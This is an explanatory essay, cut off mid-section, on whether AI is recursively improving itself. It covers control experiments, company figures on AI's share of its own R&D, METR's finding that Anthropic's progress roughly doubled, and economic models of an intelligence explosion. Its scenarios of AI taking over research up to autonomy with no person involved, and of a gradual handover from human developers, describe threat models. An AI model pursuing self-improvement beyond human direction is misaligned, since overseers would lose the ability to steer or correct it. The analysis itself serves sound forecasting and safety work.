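A system can keep getting better at a task without getting better at improving itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) set two requirements for recursive self-improvement. What the system keeps from earlier improvements must make its next revision better, and the improver must use what it has gained to produce its own next improvement. They found robots that met weaker standards, such as learning a better way to collect training data, but no physical experiment that had isolated a gain caused by recursion.

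A control run can isolate that gain. Researchers run the system twice from the same starting point, with the same tasks and compute. In the main run, each new version does the editing, while in the control run the original version does all of it. Both runs may get better at the task, but if the main run gets further, the extra gain comes from better improvers. Without the control, nobody can tell whether the later versions are better at improving or the first one would have found the same changes. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) applies a similar rule to robot skills, counting a gain as self-improvement only if there is a control to compare it with.

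In September 2026, Duan and colleagues proposed a five-level scale for self-improving AI. At the lowest level, an AI carries out improvements that people have chosen. At higher levels, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to address them. At level 5, it also improves the way it makes improvements. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the scale describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

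*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a weaker, structural form of Level 5 from a stronger, effective form. A system reaches the structural form if it changes its own method of improvement and later versions inherit and use the change. The effective form also requires evidence from an independent assessment, with comparable budgets, that the successors are better. Duan and colleagues regard it as an open question whether such gains reliably accumulate over generations.

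Hyperagents achieve the structural form, at least for the parts they can edit, and come closest to the effective form. The frozen-improver control and the transfer to math grading are good evidence that their improvers got better, although the researchers did not match the compute. The DGM also outperformed its control, but only in coding, where skill at the task and skill at self-editing are nearly the same. The Self-Taught Optimizer measured skill at improvement directly and, with GPT-4, raised it for a few rounds.

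AlphaEvolve, autoresearch, A-Evolve-Training and the agents in *ParetoRSI-Gym* all improved a model or its training, but none of these results shows that the system became better at making such improvements. Showing this for AlphaEvolve would require comparing versions that run on successive Gemini models, but newer Gemini models are better mainly for reasons unrelated to AlphaEvolve.

None of these experiments has shown an advantage that grows from one generation to the next. The hyperagents' 200-round comparison was the most direct test, and its gap of 0.03 was too small to distinguish from luck. A convincing experiment would run for several generations with equal compute and show a lead over the frozen improver that widens with each generation.

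## How much of the work of building the next model does AI already do?

The programs that rewrote their own code each improved only one scaffold, one kernel or one small model. Building a leading model takes a large company months, and in 2026 three such companies published figures on how much of that work their own AI does. AI writes most of the new code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at OpenAI it finishes nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give it. People still choose most of the directions the work takes. It is less clear whether models now improve faster. Google DeepMind found no significant change, while an outside review estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled.

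### Lines of code and hours of use

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, and its tracing has gaps, so the true share may be higher.

Lines of code are a poor measure of work, though, because one program may take 800 lines to do what another does in 100. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 useful fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but they didn't bring Anthropic's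 next model forward by four years.

Anthropic found that human review of all this code had become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change first. When Anthropic tried this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Many staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about as good, but not all of them agree.

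Figures on how much researchers use AI have a similar weakness, because they measure what goes into the research rather than its results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labor in the research organization. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, says this had reached $2,400 by October. These figures are strong evidence that researchers find agents useful, but an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full agent-workday to the total.

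### A scale for who leads

In September Anthropic tried to measure the division of work more directly. It used a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, which runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels:

- At AL0, AI plays no part in the work.
- At AL3, or "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under a person's close direction.
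- At AL4, or "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use, all without a person.

Suppose a training run keeps crashing. At AL3, an engineer might tell Claude which records to examine and what kind of fix to write. At AL4, the engineer would ask Claude to find and fix the cause. At AL5, Claude would notice the crashes and deal with them before anyone asked.

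By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic did the rating itself, using Slack messages and other internal records, and calls the index a prototype. The difference between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directs the work, which written records may not show well. An engineer might think about a problem for two days and then type a short request, which would look like light supervision. The 26% also doesn't show whether Claude leads the tasks that matter most to the next model. But a rise from almost nothing to a quarter of the work in six months is probably too large to come only from the rating method.

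In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed with this conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

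METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the work, so a company that watches only for AL5 might miss most of the change.

### How often agents finish a job

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which it describes as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

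AI agents can do some tasks that would take a person hours, but they often fail. OpenAI estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

Success also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests involving code that runs finished models for users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

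These success rates are estimates. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcome of each task and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The figures also included tasks in which a person intervened. From about February to July, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The tasks also changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from what researchers choose to delegate. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. But if they give better agents harder work, the success rate will understate the improvement.

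Anthropic's closest equivalent looks much better. Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks was 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. This doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are ahead, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are rather than how long they take, and another copy of Claude decides whether each session succeeded.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the companies' data should lower people's expectations. He found that agents at OpenAI complete tasks 80% of the time only when the tasks are about 16 minutes long, even after allowing for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. At Google, the length was about 9 minutes. Estimates from benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favor neat tasks that a computer can score,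 while real research is messy.

He makes a good case against treating a benchmark score as a description of a day's work. But an agent can be useful well below 80% if its work is easy to check. Suppose that a task would take you three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and you need half an hour to tell whether it has. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, you save on average:

0.46 × 3 − 0.5 ≈ 0.9 hours

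If checking takes an hour and a half, you lose about seven minutes instead. The same success rate can therefore speed up one kind of research and slow down another. This may be partly why agents are so popular for monitoring training runs, where it is often obvious whether a run has crashed.

### From running experiments to choosing them

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

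The models can be compared fairly because they all start from the same code. But the size of the gain depends on how slow that code was, and Anthropic warns that the gain doesn't represent a real training speed-up. Code that people have already tuned leaves less room for improvement, so AlphaEvolve's gain on a Gemini kernel was useful even though it was much smaller. People also set the goal and the checks in advance.

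In a more open-ended experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on roughly the question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores were expected to fall between that of the weak model alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

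The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the question and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, which is a serious limitation for automating AI research.

Research taste is skill in choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Anthropic tested one part of it using sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, such as following a bad lead about why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic then showed various models only the work up to that point and had each suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

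Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But these comparisons used moments when the researcher was already known to have done badly. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

How often the model would beat a researcher overall depends on how often researchers go wrong, which Anthropic doesn't report. If they made a poor choice one time in five, the model's overall rate would be about:

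0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% ≈ 29%

So the test shows that models are getting better at spotting a way out of a bad situation, but not that they choose better than researchers do. Another weakness is that the judge could see where the researcher's choice led, but had to guess how the model's suggestion would have turned out because nobody carried it out.

The test also covers only steps within a problem a researcher was already working on, so a model could be very good at those steps and still be poor at choosing which problem to work on.

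### Where the main ideas came from

OpenAI asked its researchers who had supplied the main ideas behind its two newest models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. AI models had helped carry out those ideas.

Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one of them credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, for both models.

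These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to tell who had an idea that came out of a long conversation. People may also remember their own contributions better than a machine's. Still, the difference between the two models is interesting because it appeared within about two months.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using another Epoch AI scheme, which divides AI research into six phases:

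1. Deciding what to work on and where to put resources
2. Designing research ideas and specifications
3. Building code and datasets
4. Running training, tests and hardware
5. Analyzing the results
6. Communicating findings and decisions

From January to August, the agents' output grew in every category. Research code was the largest category at the start of the year, and technical help and run monitoring grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. That share probably understates how much agents contribute to planning, since a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence while the project's code runs to thousands of lines. But it is consistent with OpenAI's own account, in which people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

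Anthropic argues that this remaining human role may matter less than it seems. Big new ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents now do well. Anthropic also expects research taste to improve as other abilities have, although it says it is unclear whether current training methods can produce it. One of OpenAI's pretraining researchers told the company that he still had better judgment than AI about which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

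### Is progress any faster?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI. By October, staff who used the strongest internal model put the figure at around 12 times in informal Slack polls.

Such answers are unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people are probably no better at estimating their own speed. And even if every researcher did 12 times as much, the company might not progress 12 times as fast, because its teams would still have to share a limited amount of compute and wait for experiments to finish.

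The alternative is to check whether the models' scores are rising faster than before. All three companies have done this with some combination of benchmarks, and they got different answers.

OpenAI tracks its progress with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, puts OpenAI's rate of improvement at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index. The comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

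In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a new model, reported no significant speed-up of the AI research process as a whole. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), another Russian news report, says this finding is based on a survey of 12 senior staff and an index of 92 tests used to track the company's models. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, 2026, compared with 0.091 before.

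The later rate is about 30% higher, a larger difference than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind doesn't count it as an acceleration because it isn't statistically significant, meaning that ordinary variation between models could have produced it. That standard is reasonable, but a considerable speed-up could go undetected in half a year of scores from a small number of models. Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

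The same data show that AI can write most of a company's code without working independently. AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but in September only 11.9% of proposed code changes came entirely from an agent, up from 7.5% in April. People remained central to choosing directions, designing experiments and working out what had gone wrong in training.

Google's leaders have sounded much more confident than the company's data warrant. In the same week as the report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create the next Gemini. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement and AI for science, wrote on X that Argon was built into its own evolution, according to the same Russian news report. He argued that self-improvement speeds up once the team responsible for the later stages of training asks for time on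 Argon instead of raw chips.

These statements don't strictly contradict the report. AI could be responsible for many of the gains while the overall pace stays about the same, if gains from other sources are shrinking. But executives have a reason to emphasize their own product's part in making the next one, so the measurements deserve more weight than these remarks.

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR, which worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to internal data, staff interviews and the scores of unreleased models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according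 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, was 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, so compute could not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the rate doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times the earlier rate. Most of the help came from researchers using AI as an assistant, not from AI working alone.

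There is a large gap between a company that moves twice as fast and staff who feel 12 times as productive. METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence.

Its main estimate has weaknesses too. The index covers easily verified tasks, on which models may be improving faster than on others. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. And the result depends heavily on a few recent models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the acceleration is real and alarming, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

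Naam explains the acceleration differently, arguing that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, although their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but their explanation could still hold because a company can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments.

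Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but anyone who accepts the 80% figure is mostly trusting METR's judgment.

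## Would each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

Better AI does research faster, but researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so later improvements take more work. The pace of improvement may therefore not double again, even though METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast. When Good argued for an intelligence explosion, he assumed that the speed-up would outweigh the added difficulty. Economists have since tried to measure which effect is stronger, using a number they call r.

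### What r means

Software efficiency is how much capability you get from a fixed amount of compute. The number r is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research to date) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. After each doubling of efficiency, the next one takes 2^(1/r) times as much research. But the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, so the work goes twice as fast. The result is:

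time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. The total time stays under 21 months however many doublings follow, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite before then.

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes eight, the third takes eleven, and the eleventh takes nearly ten years. Software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months.

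No software can be infinitely efficient, so a real system with an r of 2 would reach some limit first. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern of growth hyperbolic and note that in nature it usually slows long before becoming infinite, giving an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where growth would slow in AI research, but some limits are close. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that is already 50% efficient, which can only become twice as efficient.

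The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If they often duplicate each other's work, the doubling times change more gradually, but r = 1 is still the dividing line.

### Estimates from past research

Nobody can observe r directly. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works if both rates have been steady.

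*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) has its best data on Stockfish, the chess program. The paper converts gains in Stockfish's strength, measured 255 times from 2013 to 2024, into equivalent savings in computing time, and it measures research effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day. Simple division gives an r of 2.4, but the growth was uneven, with a large jump when Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020. A statistical model that allows for jumps gives 0.83. The first estimate implies an explosion and the second a fizzle, so the conclusion depends on the method.

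The data for four other kinds of software consisted only of an average rate of progress over several years and a count of the people who published papers on the subject. The efficiency of image recognition, for example, doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. With so little data, the results depend partly on what the researchers assumed beforehand.

Later estimates cover the AI systems people now worry about. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) extended the paper-counting method to language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked mainly at the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it, since that determines how many AI researchers a company can run. It also collected earlier figures, including one from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by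 Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The ranges below are mostly 90% or 95% intervals.

| Software | r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming (planning problems) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image recognition | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
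| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers (logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models, training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, mainly running | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. For comparison, Erdil and colleagues put r at about 0.25 for productivity in the US economy as a whole, which would make each doubling take eight times as long as the last. Returns to software research appear to diminish much more slowly. The economic figure is weak too, because their data are consistent with the measured research having no effect on productivity.

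It is surprisingly hard to count research effort. Language models use shortcuts between layers, called residual connections, that came from work on image recognition, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind them. Ho and Whitfill also tried using OpenAI's staff and compute instead of papers. On a logarithmic scale, where a doubling is 0.69, software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, then:

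r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Counting papers gives an r of 1.89 for the same kind of software. The rate of progress is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of 3, 3.5 or 10 a year, the last from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Replacing 3 with 10 would more than double r.

### What if researchers run out of chips?

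The calculation so far leaves out the chips that AI researchers need to test their ideas. A thousand researchers who share one small cluster will spend much of their time waiting, so adding more researchers does not always mean more research.

Economists often describe this with a CES production function, which stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". With equal shares for both inputs, it is:

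research output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute for experiments and L is research labor, whether human or AI, with today's amount of each set to 1. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is −1, the formula simplifies to:

research output = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

With K fixed at 1, ten times as much labor raises output to 1.82, and a million times as much raises it to 1.999998. Output can't more than double, however many researchers are added.

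The ceiling depends heavily on ρ. At ρ = −0.2, it is 2^5 = 32 times today's output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this value and gives a limit of about 30 times. At that limit, a year of software progress would take about twelve days. A compute bottleneck could therefore rule out an endless explosion without preventing a very large one.

If ρ is 0, there is no ceiling, but extra labor is worth less. With equal shares, a hundred times as much labor produces only ten times as much research. This affects r because the estimates describe what happened when companies added people and chips together. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, adding labor alone cuts the effective r to a third of its estimated value. Their estimate of 1.89 falls to 0.63, and all their others also fall below 1.

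Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labor can replace compute. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed with the relative prices of the two. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, equals 1 / (1 − ρ). If it is below 1, compute limits what extra labor can achieve. They show that an explosion on fixed chips would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that even a fixed human staff could cause an explosion, which they find implausible.

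The estimated elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute depends on how compute is measured. Using raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so labor could easily replace compute. Using the number of experiments close to the size of the leading AI models, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model used for the estimates, but this one is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

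An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company ends up with a hundred times as much compute per researcher, which is an elasticity of 2. But suppose the leading model now takes a thousand times as much compute to train. A full-size experiment is then a hundred times more expensive, and the company can afford only a tenth as many per researcher. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is 0.5.

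The data are too limited to show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't affect their estimates, but changes in it over time would. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which shows how little outsiders know about this split.

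History gives good reason to doubt that a lack of raw compute would severely limit progress. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed enormously, and if the two were poor substitutes, whichever was scarcer should have nearly halted progress, but progress continued. This argument is weaker if progress depends on near-full-size experiments, because the number of those that a company can run has changed much less. However, an AI with better research taste might need fewer of these experiments, because it could choose more promising ideas or learn more from small tests.

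### Work that AI can't speed up

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes a similar limit. It gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times as fast it becomes. If AI does 80% of the research work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the company does research 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times as fast as before. If the AI's part became instant, the company would still do research only five times as fast as before.

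The law also explains how staff can feel far more productive than their company's results suggest. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast, the overall pace would only about double. Those are roughly the figures from Anthropic's Slack polls and METR's assessment.

But AI keeps taking over more of the work. When the share left to people falls from 20% to 5% and then to 1%, the ceiling rises from 5 to 20 and then to 100. What matters is therefore how quickly the human share shrinks. Tadepalli builds this into a model in which an explosion has two requirements:

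- AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Otherwise people become the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law.
- AI has to become cheaper to run fast enough. Otherwise a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks.

To estimate how quickly the human share is shrinking, he uses METR's time horizon and the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes successfully 50% of the time. By his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do, so two doublings would reduce the human share from 20% to 8% and then to 3.2%. He attributes only 46% of the growth in the time horizon to software progress and the rest to more compute.

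Each requirement has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of cases, and uncertainty about its growth rate mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

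The model improves on treating a million weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. But it assumes that AI research divides into short and long tasks the way METR's 96 test tasks do, and real research is messier. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Efficiency is so close to the threshold of 1 that even a mild shortage of chips could push it below.

### How much past progress depended on scale

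All these estimates attribute past gains in software efficiency to research. Researchers usually measure those gains by subtracting what extra compute would explain from the total improvement in models. That method assumes a new algorithm helps small and large models equally.

Cunningham and colleagues report that Hans Gundlach and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2025. Gundlach's team found that pretraining algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale but 2.5 times as efficient at the scale of the leading models. Over five years, those rates would multiply efficiency by about 8 for small models and 98 for large ones. Many of the gains apparently depended on companies training much bigger models at the same time.

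On this evidence, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the usual model is wrong. It says that capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. They contrast it with a deliberately extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 10, so capability is 100 in either model. If AI researchers double A and nobody adds chips, the usual model gives 200. The alternative still gives 100, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. The true figure is probably between the two, since algorithms also improved for small models. But new ideas would add less capability in an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware than the historical record suggests.

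Much of what looks like better algorithms may also be better data, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of it is. Removing poor text from a training set is largely a one-time gain, but AI can help write new practice problems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop, reports that an employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal tools to make about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built himself.

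### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues combined existing estimates to see whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They calculated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make research about 15% more productive. The best available figures suggest that each point makes it about 9% more productive.

The 9% comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI tools, while Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Even if that is right, it works out at:

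4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

The same 16 points would have had to make them about nine times as productive to reach 15% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold increase is probably too high an estimate, so the real figure may be below 9% a point. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point appears to be growing. The calculation also leaves out the problem with small and large models, so the 15% threshold is only approximate.

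This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has about doubled. AI can make a company faster even if each round of improvement isn't enough to sustain the next, especially while the company is also hiring people and buying chips. Buying chips creates another feedback loop, because better models bring in money for more compute, but that loop depends on how quickly suppliers can deliver.

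### Older arguments about compounding

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated intelligence explosions on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, long before there was much data. Yudkowsky expected that one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. He argued that evolution produced human brains and human brains produced science, but neither process could quickly redesign whatever was making the improvements, as an AI could. He thought an AI's self-improvement would either die out or accelerate out of control, because a steady pace would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

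Yudkowsky also compared people with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three or four times as large, and the two lineages separated just a few million years ago, yet people are far more capable. He thought this suggested that further improvements to a mind could bring large gains without enormous effort.

Hanson accepted that AI could make the economy grow much faster, but didn't expect one project to do it alone. Farming and industry had each sped up growth, and in both cases the methods spread through trade and copying. He thought most progress comes from many small innovations in many places, and that a capable mind depends more on a large stock of knowledge than on one brilliant design. A small team would therefore have to outdo the combined efforts of everyone else.

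So far, AI development fits Hanson's picture better in some ways. Leading models need huge amounts of human knowledge and investment, and several companies have stayed close to each other in capability. Yudkowsky was closer to right about generality, since much the same training method works for law, chemistry and programming.

The estimates of r also weaken his claim that feedback must quickly die out or run away. If r is 1.07, each doubling takes about 96% as long as the one before. After ten doublings, which would make software about a thousand times as efficient, the time per doubling would have fallen by only 36%. In theory, an r slightly above 1 would eventually lead to an explosion, but for a long time the growth would be hard to distinguish from steady growth.

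In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion is implausible because intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain develops its abilities through a human body, a culture and an education, and people think with the help of books, tools and other people. Exceptionally intelligent people don't usually achieve exceptional things, which Chollet took as evidence that circumstances are often the limit. If so, improving the brain alone would bring little benefit. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries provide better tools for making discoveries, yet it seemed to advance at a steady rate despite exponential growth in effort.

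Yudkowsky replied that the environment can't explain the difference between species. A chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn to do physics. Human brains also work well in situations our ancestors never faced, including on the Moon. An AI could also start with human culture by learning from what people have already written.

Chollet was right that a mind needs more than raw intelligence, which fits the evidence that compute and experiments limit AI research. His point about science is less decisive because it amounts to a claim that r is low, which may be true of the economy but looks less true of software. More efficient AI software also immediately lets the same chips run more AI researchers, whereas scientific discoveries haven't automatically doubled the number of scientists.

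Bentley (2026) makes a practical version of the same argument, objecting that a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself in the real world. New chips take years to design and build, and faster thinking can't shorten every test. But the forecasts that use r already hold hardware fixed, and AI research has an advantage over fields like medicine because many of its experiments run entirely on computers. His objection is stronger against the idea that such a system would quickly become good at everything besides AI research.

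### Why experts still disagree

The workshop took place in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Its participants agreed that AI companies already used AI in their research, but not on where this would lead. Toner and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to four pictures of automation:

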